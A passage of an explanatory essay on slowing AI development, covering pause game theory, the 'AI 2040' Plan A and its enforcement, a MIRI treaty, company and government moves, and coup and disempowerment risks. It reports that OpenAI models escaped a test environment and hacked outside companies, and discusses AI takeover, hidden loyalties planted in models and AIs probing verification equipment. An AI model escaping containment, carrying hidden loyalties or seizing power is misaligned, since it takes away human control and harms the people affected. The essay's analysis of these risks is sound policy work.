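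The main advantage of AI 2040's approach is that more computing power may be a safer source of capability than better algorithms. Developers with plenty of chips can run enormous models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language, while developers with few chips have more reason to use smaller models that reason in internal numbers people cannot read. People may eventually have to learn to align these less readable systems, but a software pause would give them more time to prepare.

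Software also spreads more easily than hardware. A spy can copy an algorithm in seconds, but a secret project would struggle to hide a chip factory. If software kept improving during a hardware freeze, a secret project could steal the improvements and catch up. Better security would reduce this risk, as would favoring algorithms that work well only on very large numbers of chips or on the specific chips that legal projects use.

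Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer but leans toward pausing hardware first, partly because it keeps more options open. Governments can allow new chips later if the deal proves stable, but destroying chips that companies already depend on would be much harder.

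## Whether rival companies and countries can slow down together

Every pacing rule needs a government willing to impose it, and a rival could use the delay to catch up. Critics therefore object that timing is no lever if nobody can pull it. Their argument has four steps:

1. A company or country that slows down alone falls behind.
2. It then has less influence over how AI develops, and the danger remains because its rivals carry on.
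3. Each of them will therefore slow down only if the others do.
4. Rivals cannot check on one another well enough for such a deal to hold.

If all four steps of the argument are right, people who campaign for a slowdown should work on alignment instead. But the leading company or country can pause for some time before a rival overtakes it. Whether a deal to slow down can hold depends on how much monitoring costs and how quickly a country can respond to cheating.

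### What a country gives up by stopping alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but any company that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) quantifies this dilemma for two countries that each choose whether to pause or advance.

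In the example, a country values survival at 1 and full control over how AI is used at another 4. If both countries advance or both pause, they share control equally. If only one advances, it gets all the control. The chance of catastrophe, meaning a loss of control over AI or a failure on that scale, is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. When both pause, each country's payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

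| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does, so both advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. A country that pauses alone does badly mainly because it loses control. If it kept its half of the control, it would get 2.2 instead of 0.6.

Gan chose these values for illustration, and the dilemma depends on them. If control had no value, the payoff from pausing would be 0.7 or 0.6, depending on the rival's choice, and the payoff from advancing would be 0 or −0.2. Both countries would then pause without an agreement. An agreement to pause needs less policing when governments fear catastrophe more and care less about winning.

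### How long a leader can stop

A follower makes progress by doing its own research and by copying the leader, for example by training on the outputs of the leader's models. This copying, which economists call diffusion, slows down as the follower catches up, because there is less left to copy.

Suppose a leader is 40 points ahead on some scale of capability. The follower gains 1 point a month from its own research, and copying closes a tenth of the gap each month. At first the follower gains 5 points a month, and at that pace it is eight months behind. If the leader stops, however, the follower needs 16 months to catch up, because copying adds less as the gap shrinks. When the gap is 10 points, the follower gains only 2 points a month.

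In general, if the follower's own research adds *a* a month, diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of the gap each month and the gap is *G*, the follower catches a halted leader in

ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months

Gan fits a more detailed version to the AI Futures Project's estimates for the United States and China. In those estimates, China is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the United States halted. Both figures fit only if China initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from diffusion. A follower equally far behind that relied entirely on its own research would catch up in six months. American companies with similar numbers of chips and researchers are probably closer to that case, so a company that stops alone has less time before a rival catches up than a country does.

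A leader that slows down is less likely to be overtaken than one that stops. In the model, the follower's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability. The leader could cut capability research from 50% of its computing power to just under 1%, and the follower would still never overtake it. But the follower would get so close that the leader would have almost no time to react to a surprise.

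Dario Amodei has argued for extending democracies' lead over autocracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he called stopping AI development untenable, but he thought democracies could gain some time by denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years. They could use that time to build AI more carefully. In July he again called for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

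Gan's model suggests that a buffer of a year or two would be hard to get this way. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time by only 1.5 months, and halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. To add a full year, the leader would have to slow both the follower's research and its copying by at least half. Halving diffusion is still useful, because the global risk falls from 29% to 18% if the leader uses all of the added time to pause longer and do safety research.

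### Rules that help at home and hurt abroad

A rule that makes one country's AI safer can still make the world more dangerous. Gan compares several rules for the leader, assuming the follower keeps racing. The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. In the middle column, the danger ends for everyone when one country completes the takeoff period, perhaps because its AI can defend against the other's. In the last column, each country's AI stays dangerous until that country completes the period itself.

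| What the leader does | If the first to finish ends the danger | If both must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of computing power and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
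| Keeps the monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

Without a rival, the risk ceiling lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models lowers it to 68%. With a racing follower, both rules raise the global risk because they slow the leader mainly near the end of takeoff, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then catches up and runs equally dangerous systems with weaker safety research. Under the ceiling, the follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47.

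This is a serious problem for the view that most of a delay should come late. A late slowdown may be the best option under an international agreement but the worst for a country acting alone. Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay over the whole period, so they are less vulnerable to a rival that ignores them.

If both countries must finish, the leader slowing down alone reduces the risk only a little, and sharing its safety research reduces it much more. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the 12-month pause with safety research leaves a global risk of 47% instead of 94%. The leader could publish its safety methods even if the follower never agrees to slow down.

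### How long a joint pause can hold

A joint pause lowers the risk much more than a pause by the leader alone, because it can last longer. If the first to finish ends the danger, a joint pause of 12 months lowers the global risk from 80% to 27%, one of 24 months lowers it to 7%, and one of 36 months to 2.3%. But each country would still gain by cheating if it weren't caught.

In the example above, a country gets 2.5 if it complies. If it cheats, it gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the rival discovers the cheating in time, because both countries then race. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

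How much monitoring this takes depends on how much time there is to discover a secret program. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. Inspectors could then reach a 32% chance of discovery with monitoring that would take an average of 31 months to uncover a secret program. But each country's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster, and monitoring has to be more intensive.

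Monitoring also costs money. In Gan's example, each country pays 27 times the number of discoveries the monitoring could make per month. A country will refuse once the value of cooperation, minus this cost, is less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries per month needed | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
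| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. The capability gap is still as large as on the first day, so a government that tracked only the gap would miss the problem.

The date moves a lot when the assumptions change:

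| Change | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart its program | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
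| The countries are equal, and a 12-month secret advance is decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the joint pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts almost to the end of the planned 36 months. After month 31.8, too little of the pause remains for a country that cheats to catch up. The whole effect comes from growth in computing power, so an agreement that also froze the number of chips would keep the catch-up time at 12 months.

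The model is more optimistic than it looks for two reasons. First, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a rational government, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Lowering that success rate to 10% from the start would take monitoring about 3.5 times as intensive as either country would pay for. Second, the model's costs leave out countries' main objection to inspections, that inspectors may learn military or commercial secrets.

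The risks in the game are also milder than those in the rest of the model. If racing carries an 80% risk, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to resume racing isn't believable. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have lowered the risk enough, and the deal then holds until month 10.4. If racing carries a 25% risk, the threat is believable at once, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the deal lasts about three days. Halving monitoring costs extends that to 5.3 months. An agreement is therefore hard to sustain both when governments think the danger is small and when they fear it too much to respond to cheating by racing.

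The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem during the nine years of talks that led to the START treaty in 1991. The treaty limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, and inspectors visited the other side's bases. Gan cites a US assessment that treated finding a violation, judging whether it mattered and responding in time as separate problems. All three were easier for START than they would be for AI. A hundred hidden warheads would have enlarged an arsenal by less than 2%, and building thousands more would have taken years, whereas a country that breaks an AI agreement can use chips it already has.

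### AI 2040's Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown is Plan A, the deal at the center of *AI 2040*. The plan gave its name to the most cooperative of Greenblatt's five situations or took it from there, but it is much more specific. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation and expects that without such a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. The main steps are:

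1. In 2029, the United States and China agree to avoid a race. Each publicly declares its computing power, and new training runs stop while the two sides negotiate the details.
2. Training resumes under what the plan calls Total Research Transparency. Companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, and capability grows mainly because there are more chips.
3. In 2035, development pauses at the level of top human experts, and researchers work on alignment with the help of these systems.
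4. Development restarts in 2040. People hand over control only once they are confident that the AI is aligned.

Each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing. Rodriguez and Cox say the agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain.

Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few plants can make them, so the two governments could begin verification by telling these firms to supply only licensed customers and sending auditors to check. Astral Codex Ten describes this as easy, and tracking down the existing chips as only slightly harder, because most are in giant data centers. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of them are in large data centers that countries could declare, and that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion. *AI Futures Project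 Releases Plan A* (2026) gives a target of tracking 98.5% of chips. It also reports that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and that the plan assumes it would be ten years before anyone could build large amounts of computing power that inspectors cannot track.

The remaining 1.5% could still be dangerous. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research needs less than 1% as much computing power as the leader has in total. A secret project that gathered all the untracked chips could therefore do at least as much research as that follower. But the chips would probably be scattered among many owners, and gathering them would attract attention.

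Plan A's five-year pause is also more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. During the pause, the plan has the stock of chips growing by something like 60% a year instead of quadrupling. This change alone would stretch the 18.9 months to nearly five years, about as long as the plan needs. But Plan A also makes the rivals more alike by giving China nearly as many chips as the United States and making all algorithms public, and agreements between similar rivals end sooner.

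### Whether anyone would enforce it

The plan would deal with cheating through Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would put its data centers in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. If either side cheated, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centers.

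Tom Davidson, who supports the plan's basic idea, doubts that this would work. Inspectors would have to notice a violation very quickly, because an intelligence explosion might take days after years of chip accumulation, and a cheat could copy its models elsewhere before anyone attacked. It could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the verification equipment. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to help with such a search, though researchers who want to strengthen the equipment have to look for the same weaknesses.

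The punishing country would then have to destroy the data centers within hours. A country planning to cheat could first disable the shutdown mechanisms and ready troops to defend the sites. Banning each country's military from the area around its own data centers would help. But if Europe also had enough chips for an intelligence explosion, some of its data centers would have to be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so neither country could stop Europe by itself.

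Davidson worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking, but in Plan A it would discourage the country doing the punishing, which would lose its own data centers in return. China would have an extra reason to hesitate, because mutual destruction would leave each side relying on stored chips. In the plan's figures for 2040, China has more than half as much active computing power as the United States but only a tenth as many stored chips. To prevent a quick recovery, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could mean destroying most of the physical economy.

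He suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centers without human approval if they detected a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but it would require trusting AI with weapons during a slowdown meant to give people time to make AI trustworthy. Gan's form of punishment, in which the other country restarts its own program, does much less harm to the punisher. It works only if a restart months later still makes a difference, so it would not stop an intelligence explosion that takes days.

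Other critics focus on politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that deliberately vulnerable data centers could tempt a country to strike first or to act on a false alarm. Nuclear forces can be stable because enough weapons survive an attack to retaliate, but these data centers would not survive one. Friedman also notes that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains how governments would see and destroy each other's computing power but includes almost nothing about how they would make decisions together.

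The AI Futures Project anticipated many of these problems. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists seven possible failures the group acknowledges, including the initial treaty collapsing and verification research proving harder than expected. In the plan's failure scenarios, the monitoring often works but people ignore it. For example, regulators defer to companies, or a leader decides to go ahead and dares the world to respond. The group calls the plan the "least bad" one it knows, so it should be compared with a race or a shorter pause. Even Davidson thinks Plan A lowers the risk of AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance, his other main worry.

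### A treaty with no restart date

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, want to stop earlier and for longer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt work toward superintelligence until it can proceed safely, with no set date for a restart. People could keep using existing AI systems.

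The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep the hardware in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

Under these limits, a small group with unregistered chips could train a minor model in secret but not a large one, unless algorithms improved. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ relevant calculations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and about four years to reach the level at which training is banned.

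But algorithms have improved quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the limit would achieve what once took 27 times as much computing power. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make AI training more efficient or the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the hardest part to enforce, since a person can work on an algorithm with a notebook. Scher and colleagues rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers, inspections and legal penalties. As a last resort, countries could use force against a program that threatened to produce superintelligence.

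The treaty avoids several of Plan A's dangers. Companies would not spend the 2030s building expert-level AI or publishing dangerous algorithms, so a country that broke the deal would start with much less advanced AI. But governments would have to give up most of the benefits of better AI indefinitely, and human researchers would have to do more of the alignment work. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that further progress in AI could make the treaty less effective.

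### What the companies have done

Anthropic's record illustrates the pressure on a company that acts alone. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Four months later, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

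OpenAI also moved toward slowing down after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development.

*Pacing the Frontier* followed within days. The letter says that each company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow" and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. On the first day, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.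 Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, was absent.

The letter got this much support partly because it asks for little. People could sign it without believing that AI should slow down now, or ever. Soares thought the wording was too soft for a technology that many experts think could destroy civilization. He also doubted that the security measures and oversight it mentions would restrain a superintelligence. The letter still weakens the claim that nobody in the industry wants a slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, became substantially more optimistic about the world's choices after it appeared.

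Other companies favor spreading AI more widely. Four days before the letter, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that open models, which anyone can download, help defenders, and he gathered support from Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against control by a few companies and governments. No company or government can recall a model once it is public, so open models make a later slowdown harder to enforce. Investors also have reasons to resist a slowdown, because about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, by Axios's estimate.

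### What the governments have done

In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, the news pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. But the administration has not supported slowing the whole field. After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September, President Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

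The United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. China called the talks an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

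In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The talks involve no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

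These steps fall far short of Plan A, under which each country would count the other's chips and inspect its data centers. An alert channel depends on governments reporting their own accidents, and a government secretly advancing its AI would have no reason to do so. Exchanging test methods could do more, because it would give both countries some practice in the inspections that a pause would need. It would also lower the risk even in a race if it made Chinese safety research as good as American research.

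## Dangers of a fast transition even if AI is aligned

Most supporters of a slowdown worry mainly about losing control of AI. But an AI that does exactly what its operator wants can still help the operator stage a coup, win a war or design a weapon. Some people would therefore slow AI down even if researchers had solved alignment. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI that can do research will fit decades of technical change into a few years.
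2. Some of the changes will be dangerous and hard to reverse.
3. People and institutions will keep making decisions at close to their present speed.
4. They will therefore have less time for each decision and will make worse mistakes.
5. Aligned AI can't prevent all of these mistakes, because some will happen before it is good enough to help, and others will be what its operator wants.

Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of losing control of AI, such as a world war, a permanent dictatorship, or people permanently losing influence over their own societies.

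In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo lists five problems that a race to superintelligence creates. From least to most worrying, they are misuse by small groups, the loss of nearly all jobs, a third world war, extreme concentration of power, and loss of control over AI, which is the only one that alignment directly solves.

### A century of change in ten years

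MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technical progress in less than a decade. They start from a formula in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to

*S*^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4)

Here *S* is the amount of research effort and *A* is the level of technology. The negative power means advances get harder as technology improves. At the usual rate of about 1.25% a year, technology becomes 3.5 times as advanced over a century, which makes the next advance about 20 times as hard. To fit that century into ten years, progress must also be ten times as fast as usual. By the end of the decade, research effort must therefore be 200^(4/3), or about 1,200, times what it was at the start.

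MacAskill and Moorhouse round this to 1,000, then multiply by ten because AI can't replace laboratories and physical experiments. They expect AI research effort to grow at least ten-billion-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort, far more than the 10,000-fold increase required.

The result depends on whether extra researchers remain useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a more pessimistic formula, in which many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Ten million times as much research effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before accounting for advances getting harder. They admit the case is no longer clear under this formula.

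To show how such speed would affect decisions, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The Second World War would last about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in 1962, would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

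The danger comes from technology speeding up more than people do. If people had also thought and talked ten times as fast, the same events would have happened, only sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Institutions have fixed schedules too. In 2020 the US drug regulator met to consider Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If technology advanced ten times as fast, it would change as much during a month's wait as it now does in ten months.

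Aligned AI could speed up institutions as well. It could gather evidence, draft treaties and forecast how a rival will respond. Kokotajlo expects society to change faster than people can manage today but much more slowly than AI thinks. But the work people keep for themselves limits the gain, as it does in alignment research. If AI did 80% of the work in a 13-day crisis, and did it a hundred times as fast as people, the leaders would still need 65 hours, about twice the 31 they would have. To finish in time, people would have to do less than a tenth of the work, and they might then be approving decisions they don't understand.

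### Weapons and rivalry

An AI that faithfully serves a government will help it build weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that ten billion armed drones the size of a large beetle, more than one for every person on Earth, would take up about 160,000 cubic meters. One large aircraft hangar has a volume of 260,000 cubic meters, so a country could hide such an arsenal.

New defenses can be dangerous too. A nuclear power with a working missile shield could attack without fearing retaliation, so a rival that saw the shield coming might strike first. If the shield took 20 years to build, the rival would have time to find ways around it or negotiate limits, but with only one year, it might see striking first as its only option.

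Accelerating growth can also turn a small lead into a large one. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, two economies follow the same path, with the leader one period ahead. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's after one period and 150 times as large after two. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would not change.

A slower transition gives leaders more time for each crisis, but it may also expose them to more crises. Suppose a fast transition brings 15 crises, and each has a 3% chance of turning into a major war because leaders are rushed. The chance of at least one such war is 37%. If slowing down cuts the chance per crisis to 1%, the risk over 15 crises falls to 14%. But if the transition takes three times as long and brings 45 crises, the risk is 36%, almost the same as in the fast transition.

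Whether slowing down helps therefore depends on what causes the crises. If each new weapon causes one, the crises are a step risk, and slowing down doesn't change their number but gives more time to handle each one. If they come from years of hostility between rivals, they are a state risk, and a longer transition brings more of them. A slowdown that the rivals agree on might also reduce the hostility, whereas one that a country imposes on its rival could increase it.

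### Seizing power with fewer people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to them personally. Someone involved in training a model could give it a loyalty that stays hidden until an army or government relies on it. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

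*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an example of exclusive access, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of their company's next model. Without effective oversight, they begin using it to gain power for themselves. This kind of coup needs only a handful of conspirators, whereas a traditional one needs many, any of whom might talk.

Kokotajlo thinks this makes AI more dangerous to a democracy than its own nuclear weapons. Rodriguez and Cox quote him as saying that a president could hardly use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator of the United States, but that superintelligence would be extremely effective in internal political struggles. He also worries that a company could swing elections by giving its chatbot a bias too subtle to detect.

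Making AI obey its operator doesn't prevent any of this, and may make it easier, since an AI that might disobey is a poor tool for a coup. The risk depends on the alignment target, meaning whose wishes or which principles the AI follows. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if it is told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. Developers could train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power, as some soldiers would. But anyone who can retrain the AI can undo this, so outsiders also need a way to check which version is running.

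A coup could also lead to a loss of control. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust AI with enormous power and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people will be able to seize power with AI's help before AI could seize it alone, because helping people who already have some power is easier for AI than acting alone. If they are right, society can't wait for an aligned superintelligence to prevent such a takeover, because the people attempting it might already control the superintelligence.

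A slower transition helps if courts, legislatures and rival companies get comparable AI in the meantime. The AI 2040 plan aims for this by letting other companies and countries catch up. But a pause that only stops the release of new models could make the danger worse, because a company's insiders would keep the best model while everyone else used an older one.

Governments have long divided their armed forces so that no single commander can take over. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing control over AI helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Ten agencies with separate AI systems offer little protection if all ten rent their computers from one company. The paper also notes that democracies now decline more often through elected leaders expanding their own powers than through classic coups. Leaders can expand their powers slowly, so a slower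 transition does less to prevent this kind of decline.

### Losing influence without a revolt

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to labor, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Shops sell what people want because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work.

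Governments also depend on people to pay taxes, serve in the army and carry out the law. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil revenue. Oil-funded governments are often less responsive to their citizens because they need them less. People might still vote, but a government that could run the economy and the police without them would lose little by ignoring the result.

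In the past, an ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading however much it harms its believers.

People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI does what its owner asks. A company might replace its staff because its competitors have done so, and a government might automate its army because its rivals have. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough. People might stay rich but have little say in decisions or, in a worse outcome, become unable to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

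Fixing one part of the problem can worsen another. If workers lose their wages, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens then rely for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

Slowing AI down mostly postpones this process, because the competitive pressure exists at any speed. Suppose labor's share of income falls from 60% to zero in ten years, or in 20 if AI advances half as fast. If people need 15 years to establish new protections, such as a citizens' ownership stake in AI that no government can take away, only the slower path gives them enough time. If they never start, they will lack those protections on either path.

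The effect of a slowdown also depends on which kinds of AI it delays. The agreement in AI 2040 delays AI that could overpower people, but not AI that can do their jobs. In the plan, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and most people live on a citizens' dividend. People would therefore lose the bargaining power of their labor during the slowdown.

That is a reason to negotiate protections early, while workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes. Agreement is also easier before anyone knows who will win, because uncertainty gives countries a reason to share that the winner won't have. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

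*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A lasting halt to that progress would prevent disempowerment only if it began before AI could replace most workers. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment. They suggest measuring it first, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

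### How a slowdown can concentrate power

Someone has to enforce a slowdown, and whoever can stop AI development everywhere has enormous power. Nora Belrose, who is optimistic about alignment, argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

The size of this danger depends on the kind of slowdown. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, distinguishes several kinds in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. A company that drops out of the race gains no power over anyone, while a national regulator gains some but doesn't have to own the technology. The US aviation regulator, for example, certifies aircraft without building any, and many companies still compete to make them.

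The danger is greater between countries. To approve a new American model, an international body might need to examine secret methods, and the United States would fear that some of the inspectors worked for China. Countries could avoid this by merging their rival projects, or one country could become strong enough to impose its own rules. Both options put the most powerful AI under fewer people's control.

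Longer pauses also need more intrusive enforcement, because algorithms keep improving. Carlsmith estimates that, at the recent rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, but eventually inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as data centers. Carlsmith finds such surveillance much scarier than monitoring chips. He thinks controls on computing power might hold for at least a few years, so a two-year pause carries much less of this danger than a 20-year one.

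A pause might also be hard to end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett doubts that companies could prove within decades that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. The growing compute overhang would give governments another reason to extend the pause. Carlsmith suggests expiry dates and several independent oversight bodies. An expiry date would make it harder for officials to keep their emergency powers, but it could end a pause before the alignment work was finished.

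Racing also concentrates power. A company or country that reaches superintelligence months before anyone else may be able to dominate the world without the help of an international agency. *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties* argues that even a plan to spread AI widely requires slow progress, monitoring of chips and a way to shut down a country that breaks the rules. Opposing enforcement is therefore not enough to avoid tyranny, and people who fear it have to compare how much power the enforcers would have with how much the winner of the race would have.

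MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting the transition earlier would reduce its peak speed without any enforcement. If researchers improved algorithms faster now, less room for improvement would remain when AI began to automate research, and a shortage of chips would limit progress sooner. Institutions would get a longer and gentler transition, but alignment researchers would have less time before it began. The idea is therefore attractive only to someone who thinks alignment is going well.

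### Which dangers respond to delay

Delay and better alignment targets reduce different dangers:

| Danger | Effect of delay | Effect of a better alignment target |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed decisions | Large, if leaders use the time | Some, if AI gives honest advice |
| War between rivals | More time for each crisis, but possibly more crises | Small, unless rivals can verify each other's AI |
| Coup by a small group | Large if others catch up, harmful if insiders keep the best AI | Large, if outsiders can check which AI is running |
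| Gradual loss of influence | Mostly postpones it, unless people build new protections | Small |
| Misuse of a model anyone can download | Some before release, almost none afterward | Almost none, because users can retrain the model |

Alignment research and delay help least with the loss of human influence and the misuse of public models. Halting AI permanently before it could replace most workers would prevent much of the loss of influence, but people would also give up nearly all the benefits that make them want advanced AI. Without a permanent halt, they would need laws and forms of ownership that keep their influence when nobody needs their work. Whether a delay prevents misuse depends on how long defenders need before a dangerous ability becomes public. If protecting people against an engineered virus takes three years and a model that can design one is a year from release, delaying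 the release by two years could prevent a disaster, but only if someone spends all three years building the defenses.

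## Limiting the damage when prevention fails

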